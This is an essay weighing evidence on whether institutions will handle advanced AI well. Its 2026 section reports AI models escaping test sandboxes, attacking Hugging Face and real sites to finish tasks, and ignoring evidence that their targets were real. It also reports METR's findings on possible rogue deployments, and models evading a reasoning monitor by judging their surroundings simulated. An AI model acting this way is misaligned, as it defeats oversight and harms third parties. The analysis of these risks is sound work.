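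Countries might start with something easier, such as sharing safety technology, but nuclear history suggests this is difficult too. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because explaining how to make it safe could reveal secrets about how it worked.

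### A century in a decade

Institutions had plenty of time in most of the successes. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the final campaign against smallpox took ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could leave institutions much less time, because it would speed up research in almost every field.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the growth of AI research labour. Each year, AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power as the year before. Together these allow about 25 times as many copies each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. AI currently does too little of the world's research for this to matter much. But if AI and human researchers each contributed one unit of effort and the trends continued,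 a year later AI would contribute 25 units and people 1.04, so the total would have grown thirteenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth like this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what that would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a decade. Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that if the participants had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

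The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and institutions don't. If everything sped up equally, people would make the same decisions, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speedup in technology to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the thirteen years that governments needed for the Montreal Protocol would contain 130 years' worth of technological change.

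The argument is weakest where it assumes that more research effort will lead to more progress. Some research has to wait for slow or expensive experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less of a speed-up in fields such as drug development and particle physics. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people take decades to adopt a new technology. But a dangerous technology can do harm without spreading through the whole economy, since a single government or group could use a new weapon. Even with only a threefold speed-up, about forty years' worth of technological change would happen during thirteen years of diplomacy.

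The mathematician John von Neumann raised this worry in 1955. His most hopeful answer, quoted in Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), was that people have survived such trials before and may have "a congenital ability to come through". Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, agrees that people have done surprisingly well so far, but he thinks superintelligence makes this hope more doubtful because it could create problems faster and become a threat itself.

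AI might also speed up institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that governments are already using them when they need them. Carlsmith thinks AI labour could make new ways of restraining AI practical, but he expects it to help less with restraint than with technical research, because restraint depends on people's interests and choices. The tools would also have to be safe. No earlier hazard could help people control it, so the record provides little evidence of how well this would work.

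### One try or many

The smallpox campaign could recover from mistakes because it could try a better approach on the next outbreak. One of the main disputes about AI is whether its developers will have the same chance. AI Impacts notes that most technologies become more dangerous as people build more of them, so someone worried about nuclear waste will probably think that two power plants are twice as bad as one. With AI, one powerful system might threaten the whole world. If so, rules as strict as those for nuclear power would be too weak, because they still allow an occasional disaster.

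Yudkowsky defends the pessimistic view in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, from May 2026. One of his examples is Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers knew they couldn't repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This broke the radio link they needed to fix the mistake, and they never heard from the probe again. He thinks plans to correct a superintelligence after building it could fail in the same way.

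He also uses the fall of France in 1940 as an analogy. French soldiers had many chances to learn from individual fights, and French generals had studied the First World War, but the country had only one chance to stop the invasion. In the same way, developers can make and fix thousands of mistakes with weaker AI systems and still have only one try with the first system able to take over.

His critics stress how much developers can learn along the way. Carlsmith wants safety standards that require developers to show each new level is safe before they start on the next. One reader who commented on *Irretrievability* thought that pointing to such learning misses the question, which is whether developers can learn as much from weaker systems as they need to know. Nobody has a good way to measure either amount.

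France's generals learned some wrong lessons from experience. SARS prepared Taiwan well for COVID-19 because the two diseases were so similar. So the lessons from weaker AI should be most useful if each new generation of systems behaves much like the last, but Yudkowsky expects the important differences to appear at the worst possible moment.

In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people. That forecast still leaves room for a smaller disaster to serve as a serious warning. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but it helped turn Americans against nuclear power. A far deadlier AI accident could have a much bigger effect, though Yudkowsky expects that if thousands of self-driving cars crashed into each other, governments would just regulate the cars.

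## How AI has been handled so far

When Muehlhauser asked in 2013 whether elites would handle AI well, he had to judge them mostly by how they had handled other dangers. By the end of 2026, companies and governments had been dealing with powerful AI for several years. Some people think this history is now better evidence than the record on nuclear weapons or pandemics, because using it doesn't require choosing a reference class. Others reply that it is short and concerns systems weaker than the ones they fear. The standard for good handling is the same as for the older hazards.

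### Developers

#### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy. It described abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level of ability would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

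Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it did so partly because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a line. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results were only weak evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and the company had stronger models by the time they finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not yet possible.

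The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now sets public, non-binding goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. An executive told *TIME* that there was no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

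Anthropic followed its old policy while it could afford to. In May 2025 it introduced safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the original one. Anthropic then dropped its commitment to pause before reaching the levels at which pausing would have cost the most. Pessimists would have predicted this, since most of the hazards that people contained quickly were cheap to contain. Anthropic's defence resembles Carlsmith's example of two countries, in which each does better to race if the other is racing. That defence works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would take its place.

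#### Models that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had got into outside systems. A partner company had built the tests and left the internet connection open by mistake, although the instructions said there was none. In October Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal (Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal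 use*, 2026).

Although the damage seems to have been limited, the developers handled these tests badly, because isolating a dangerous experiment is a well-known precaution. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the setup of the test environment. At Goldsboro a last safety device held after the others had failed, but Anthropic's tests had little protection beyond that single layer.

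The company did much better after the discovery. It paused its cybersecurity tests, built a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and asked its testing partners to check the isolation before every run. It also widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other case as serious. For comparison, many of the details of Goldsboro took decades to become public.

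Anthropic also corrected its account. In July it had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Its tests before release hadn't revealed anything this serious. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model involved did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for a system with access to anything important.

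METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

#### A faster pace of research

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, study their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The four rivals did well to allow the evaluation, but its conclusion was worrying.

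METR then spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported the results, published on 5 November, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the models would make nearly four years' worth of progress, at the old rate, while a law took two years to pass. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, which people still direct.

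Staff using the strongest internal model reported that it made them about twelve times as productive, but that figure deserves much less weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

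METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other internal data, and found that the public version understated how much the work was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence behind METR's estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a good one, but outsiders can't tell how much of the blacked-out material it covers, and the company benefits commercially from the redactions either way.

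Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic had asked for the outside review, which seems to have worked as a check.

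#### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The organisers also point to the dropped pause. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that they allege the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while supporting regulation in public.

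Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment from The National, which published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Its leaders had answered similar criticism earlier in the autumn. In September a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October Amodei replied at length to a critic, Nathan Calvin, and listed choices that had cost the company money, including heavy filtering of biological information, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were costly but still thinks the company may fall short of what the situation needs.

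Some of the signatories have interests of their own, including a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and a co-founder of Hugging Face. The charge about racing doesn't depend on their motives, because Anthropic itself told investors in a filing that each version of Claude helps to build the next. The rest of the industry isn't obviously doing better. In July the Future of Life Institute, a think-tank whose co-founder Max Tegmark signed the statement, graded nine companies on safety, and Anthropic came first with a C+. No company got an A in any category, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

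### Governments

#### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from their tests.

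Europe adopted the law in 2024, before any of these incidents, so it prepared for a danger that experts had described but few people had experienced. Most governments failed to do that before COVID-19. But the Commission has not yet shown that it will use its powers against a large company, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers these tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before their release and found one of the summer's incidents, but the country has no general AI law. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will promote it while leading the G20 in 2027. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill,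 although in September a parliamentary committee had called for a bill. Baruch's plan for atomic energy also began as a set of principles from one government, and the hard part was getting rivals to accept inspection.

#### The United States

In 2023 US President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report on them to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but in June 2026 he signed his own, setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to evaluate advanced models and get early access to them. The White House later announced a framework for these evaluations but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

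On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee this, let an outside party assess it, and report the results to a committee of the board. Most of this repeated what the leading companies had already promised, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points out, though according to the accord it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said he would never stifle the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

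The same government can also act quickly. In June it blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later. It also demanded that Anthropic remove some restrictions on military use of its models, and the two are still in court over this. In both cases the government was thinking about national advantage.

In June, two members of the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would license independent auditors and require the leading developers to hire them. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not just whether it followed its own rules. The draft would also stop states from regulating model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterm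 elections, and that Republican leaders were sceptical too.

In September the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. It would also override some state laws. The company's head of federal affairs said that federal rules should replace state ones only if the federal rules were very strong, and he promised to revise the text. The blogger thezvi includes his explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that the draft fell well short of that standard.

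For now, the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill, SB 315, that adds audits to check that companies follow them. These laws make it harder for a company to quietly abandon a precaution, but mostly let the company decide which precautions to take.

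#### The rest of the world

Governments have built more institutions for AI than they had for pandemics at a comparable stage. By early 2025 the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They also note that many international efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. China has rules on labelling and assessing AI-generated content, and the United Nations has agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) welcome these steps but say the system is fragmenting, partly because countries are using export controls to gain an advantage over one another.

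### Coordination

Since nobody wants to slow down alone, much depends on whether rivals can agree to slow down together. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on controlling the pace of development. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning in a widely shared post that AI could cause human extinction. Three days later, Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026).

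Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for that article thought the companies might also gain from these warnings. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and companies that call for rules can help to write them. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening, such as military use. Her criticism can be fair even if the danger of extinction is real. What the companies give up is a better test of their sincerity, and a pause in training at least requires some sacrifice.

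On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that by publicly supporting a slowdown, the companies' leaders illegally agreed to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Antitrust law exists to stop such agreements because they harm customers, and a court can't easily tell them from an agreement between AI companies worried about safety. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 didn't face this problem because they weren't selling anything to customers.

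Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Under the White House accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggested that this provision could serve as the waiver. But the accord is voluntary, so it might not protect the companies in court. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

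Companies have also struggled with smaller agreements. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*. Testing models already on sale ought to be one of the easiest ways for them to cooperate, so their failure to agree on it is a bad sign for harder agreements.

President Xi visited the White House in September, and the US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI. Within days, by 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls to work with China on making AI safe. He had also dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. In Carlsmith's example, each country holds back only if both leaders believe the danger is large, and by his own account Trump does not.

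### Three forecasts

#### Yudkowsky: no fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In a group, each person sees that the others look calm and decides there is no emergency. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that no event would serve as such an alarm for advanced AI.

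The events of 2026 are the best test so far. An advocacy group called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, agreed with Amodei that development should slow down. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the fear of runaway AI, and the president of the United States called it a hoax. This split between those who responded to the warning and those who dismissed the danger is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted.

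He was less right to expect that people who called for action would keep fearing they would look foolish, since by September the heads of several leading companies were giving such warnings in public. The forecast is also hard to confirm because it covers all the time until advanced AI arrives, so an alarm that everyone accepted could still refute it next year.

#### Soares: warning shots change little

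Soares cited the pandemic to argue that governments that fail at easier tasks after a warning will also fail at AI. The summer's incidents were only a mild warning, with limited damage and no reported deaths. Governments' reactions have mostly fit his prediction, especially in the United States, where the main result was an accord that the companies can ignore. The EU may do more, but it is using a law it passed before the incidents, and Soares's claim is about how much warnings change what governments do.

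Companies responded more than his argument might suggest. Anthropic paused tests and some training, and OpenAI paused training of its strongest models. Shah and Hubinger had said they mainly hoped a warning shot would bring change at the companies. But according to METR's figures, Anthropic's research was still accelerating through October, so the company was making its work safer without obviously slowing it down.

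It is too early to conclude that Soares was entirely right about governments. The United States banned funding for dangerous virus research six years after COVID-19 began, and the attack on Hugging Face happened less than five months ago.

#### Barnett: rules that test for deception

In 2023 Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He said that rigorously testing a model in a simulation, or using a second model as a lie detector, would count, for example. He was partly answering Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and doubted that governments would ever require tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool.

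No American rule clearly meets this description yet. The state laws require companies to publish their plans and, in Illinois, to submit to audits, but they don't prescribe tests for deception. The bill with independent auditors would come closer. Barnett has eight years left, which is plenty of time given that several states have already passed laws. According to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Archive*, the November midterms also favoured candidates who back AI regulation.

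He was right that people would pay attention, since the dangers of AI are now a subject for presidents, courts and elections. He was also right that researchers would demonstrate the problem. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating was possible, and in simulations that model tried to break out, attack other systems and get around monitoring. His optimism about steady progress looks less justified. Biden's order, which he had cited as a clear sign that society was taking AI seriously, lasted less than fifteen months.

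Habryka's doubt has also gained some support. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In simulated tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in the real world. The United States could therefore adopt the rules Barnett predicted, and he would win his bet, but the tests could still miss a model that is good at deceiving.

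### Events that would favour each view

Everybody expects more voluntary pledges, so another White House accord would change little. These developments would say more:

| Development | Would favour Yudkowsky and Soares | Would favour Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| American law | Congress overrides state laws and leaves testing voluntary | Congress requires outside auditors who can stop a release |
| EU investigations | The Commission drops them, or they drag on for years | The Commission orders changes and the companies make them |
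| Manchester Compact | The G20 adopts principles with no way to check them | The United States and China both accept outside checks |
| Slowdown talks | The lawsuit or rivalry ends them | Companies slow down together, and outsiders confirm it |
| A more harmful incident | Governments blame one company's mistake or race harder | Binding rules follow within a year or two |

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, expect companies to cut corners until accidents lead to rules, so several entries in the last column could also support their view. METR's next estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving will be a stronger test of it. If the figure falls from 1.9 towards 1, AI research will look like other industries that got a one-time boost from a new tool. If it reaches 3 or 4, the systems will be speeding up their own development, which is the kind of discontinuity Narayanan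 said would limit the comparison with electricity.

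## How far the record should move an estimate

Someone who thinks institutions have handled past hazards badly needs two estimates to decide how much worse that makes the outlook for AI: how much the record lowers the chance that people will handle AI well, and how much more dangerous AI becomes if they handle it badly. Nobody has measured either. Figures below that don't come from a named person are illustrations, and readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the calculation.

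### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

No country used a nuclear weapon in war from 1946 to 2026. How much evidence those 81 years provide depends on how likely they were at a given level of risk. If the risk was 1% every year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use was 0.99^81, or about 44%.

| Risk of nuclear use each year | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
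|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8.5% | 95% |

The safe years are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, since they were about eleven times as likely if the risk was 0.1%. But they were only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who began by thinking those two figures equally likely should now be 68% sure of the lower one. It would take about 254 safe years for the record to be ten times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%.

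Suppose instead that someone gave equal weight to all three figures in 1945. They would have put the chance of nuclear use in any 50-year period at 41%. After 81 years without nuclear use, they should put it at about 20% for the next 50. The optimists are right that this is a real improvement, but a one in five chance still reflects poorly on human competence.

The real risk also varied over time, and was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 than in October 1992. The calculation also leaves out the near misses, which are the main subject of disagreement over how much of the record is due to luck and how much to management.

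### The anthropic shadow

A count of safe years may also be biased, because only survivors can do the counting. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people who estimate risks from history will therefore underestimate the worst ones. For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth within the last million years, because nobody would have survived it. They wrote mainly about natural disasters, but the same reasoning would undermine any comfort people take from having avoided a war that could end humanity.

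Suppose a volcanic eruption big enough to threaten the species has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption over that period. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only one in eleven of these has an eruption in its past. If the inhabitants relied on their history, they would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when it is really 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

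Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is mistaken. In his analogy, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, so her catch shows nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish there, the big holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Sarah has to use everything she knows, including facts about the net, just as survivors have to use the fact that life has lasted so long.

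To see why this matters, suppose there are a million dangerous planets and a million quiet ones, and that an eruption on either kind kills everyone there nine times out of ten.

| | Dangerous planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption in each period | 1 in 2 | 1 in 11 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

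An inhabitant who knows only that life has lasted eleven periods should think their planet is about 280 times as likely to be quiet as dangerous. If they then find traces of exactly one eruption, the odds in favour of a quiet planet fall to 72 to 1, because 39% of the surviving dangerous planets have had exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of the surviving quiet ones.

Thomas thinks people who worry about the anthropic shadow consider only the bad news and overlook how few dangerous planets lasted that long. If eruptions never killed anyone, the odds after one eruption would still be 72 to 1, so the inhabitants can take their history at face value.

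Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's eruptions. Her existence doesn't depend on them, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her and she can estimate the risk in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts as Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why they should reach different answers.

#### Two ways to count survivors

Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute one of his steps, which concerns whether the number of people in a possible world should affect how likely we think it is. Lukas Finnveden showed how much can depend on this in a comment on *How good is humanity at coordination?*. He started with even odds that humans are competent and invented these chances for what happens once they have nuclear weapons:

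| | If humans are competent | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| Only 5% of people survive | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Finnveden calculated that someone who reasons this way should now be 87.5% sure that humans are competent. Ordinary updating on the fact that everyone survived gives the same answer, because survival was seven times as likely if humans are competent.

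Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person reasons as if they were a random person among those who exist. If humans are competent, about 99% of those people live in worlds where everyone survived. If they are not, the figure is still 91%, because worlds where everyone dies have nobody in them and worlds where 5% survive have very few. Finding that everyone survived is therefore almost no evidence of competence, and the probability that humans are competent comes out at 52%.

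Finnveden didn't trust the 52%, because it depends on which people you count as people you could have been. He had counted only people alive today. If we include, say, 100 billion people who lived before the bomb, the self-sampling answer rises to 87%. Another commenter thought he should consider only one possible world at a time, which would make the answer 70%. More nuclear history can't settle this disagreement, because everyone in the discussion agreed about what happened.

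Rohin Shah pointed out that the selection effect matters much less for disasters that most people survive. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of no nuclear use in 81 years is 44%. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity, 47% of the people looking back would find no war in their past, even under the self-sampling assumption, so the selection effect would change almost nothing. If a war killed 95% of humanity, 94% of the people looking back would find none, and a safe history would hardly help them tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

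Finnveden also recalled that Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, had said on a podcast that these effects change the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. Sandberg's calculation used statistics on near misses, but Finnveden didn't know of a written version.

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a stranger reason for doubt. If we live in a computer simulation, and whoever runs it shuts down worlds that have a nuclear war, even a survivable war would never appear in our past. But he tentatively concluded that people should still treat the safe years as evidence, because their choices matter most if they are not in a simulation.

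### Scoring the bets

Shlegeris would be ahead by 6 to 1 on each reckless act that happened (30% against 5%), under the bets he imagined making in 1945. But an optimist who was 90% sure that nobody would fire a nuclear weapon would be ahead by 3 to 1 on that outcome (90% against 30%).

If three reckless acts happened and they were independent, the odds favor Shlegeris by 216 to 1. Adjusting for the outcome bet reduces the odds to 72 to 1, which would make a judge who started out neutral almost 99% sure that Shlegeris understood the world better.

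But the acts weren't independent. The Soviet dead hand, the bombers the United States kept in the air, and Eisenhower's permission for commanders to launch without orders from Washington all came largely from fear of a surprise attack. If one of them made the others nearly certain, the three count as one act. The odds would then favor Shlegeris's view by only 2 to 1, and the judge would be 67% sure of it.

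He should also lose points for reckless acts that he thought fairly likely but that never happened. Each of these favours the optimist by about 1.4 to 1. Suppose the two had written down ten possible acts in 1945:

- If three of them happened, Shlegeris is ahead by 25 to 1 on the acts.
- If two happened, he is ahead by 3 to 1, and the outcome bet cancels his lead.
- If one happened, the optimist is ahead even before they count the outcome.

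Nobody wrote such a list in 1945, and anyone who writes one now will think first of the acts that happened.

David Manheim, another commenter, objected that people also took steps to reduce the danger. Governments signed arms treaties and persuaded several former Soviet republics to renounce nuclear weapons. Manheim thought that if Shlegeris had bet every year that nobody would take such a step, he would have won in many years but not all. He added that it is hard to judge fairly what odds people would have offered, since everyone now knows what happened.

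How people behaved probably favours Shlegeris modestly. His lead would disappear if the optimist is right that Shlegeris would really have given no more than, say, a 10% chance to nobody firing a weapon, because the outcome bet would then favour the optimist by 9 to 1.

### From past handling to AI

Suppose people are 70% likely to handle AI well if their institutions are competent and 20% likely if not. Someone who thinks the institutions are 50% likely to be competent should then put the chance of handling AI well at 45%, the average of 70% and 20%.

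If the record persuades them that the chance of competence is only 25%, the chance of good handling falls by just 12.5 points, to 32.5%, because competent institutions sometimes fail and incompetent ones sometimes get things right. To lower the chance of competence that far, the record has to triple the odds against it (a likelihood ratio of 3), which is a lot to get from a few linked cases.

The effect is smaller still if the record may not apply to AI, as people who stress the reference class problem believe. If it has an even chance of applying, the forecast is the average of 45% and 32.5%, or about 39%. The effect is also small if general competence makes little difference to how well AI is handled. If good handling is 50% likely with competence and 40% likely without it, even a fully relevant record lowers the forecast only from 45% to 42.5%.

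How companies and governments have handled AI so far is also evidence. Anthropic's dropped pledge and the voluntary White House accord suggest incompetence, while Europe's AI Act and the companies' willingness to let METR study their internal models suggest competence. Here are the chances of good handling if the combined evidence is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

| Evidence from AI itself | Ignoring the record | Record has an even chance of being relevant | Record fully relevant |
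|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 39% | 32.5% |
| Twice as likely if institutions are incompetent | 37% | 32% | 27% |
| Twice as likely if institutions are competent | 53% | 47% | 40% |

Mildly good news about AI offsets more than half of the drop that a bad record causes in the estimate. Strong bad news makes the record nearly irrelevant, but strong good news does not. If the handling of AI so far were ten times as likely under incompetent institutions as under competent ones, someone who ignored the record would put the probability of good handling at 25%, and someone who gave it full weight would put it at 22%. If the handling so far were ten times as likely under competent institutions, the same two people would say 65% and 58%, so the record would still lower the estimate by about seven points.

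The table also overstates how much the record adds, because it treats the record and the handling of AI as independent evidence even though great-power rivalry has influenced both.

### From handling to risk

How much poor handling adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on how hard AI is to control. If the record lowers the estimated chance of good handling, the estimated risk rises by the size of that drop multiplied by the difference between the risk under bad handling and the risk under good handling. For example, a drop from 45% to 32.5% raises the estimated risk by one-eighth of that difference.

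| How hard AI is to control | Risk if people handle it well | Risk if they handle it badly | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 1% | 5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 43.75% |
| Nearly impossible | 90% | 95% | 92.75% | 93.4% |

The same bad record adds half a point in the easy case and about six points in the hard one. It also adds little when control is nearly impossible, because even good handling would rarely save anyone. The record matters most to people who think AI is dangerous but manageable.

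#### Carlsmith's split

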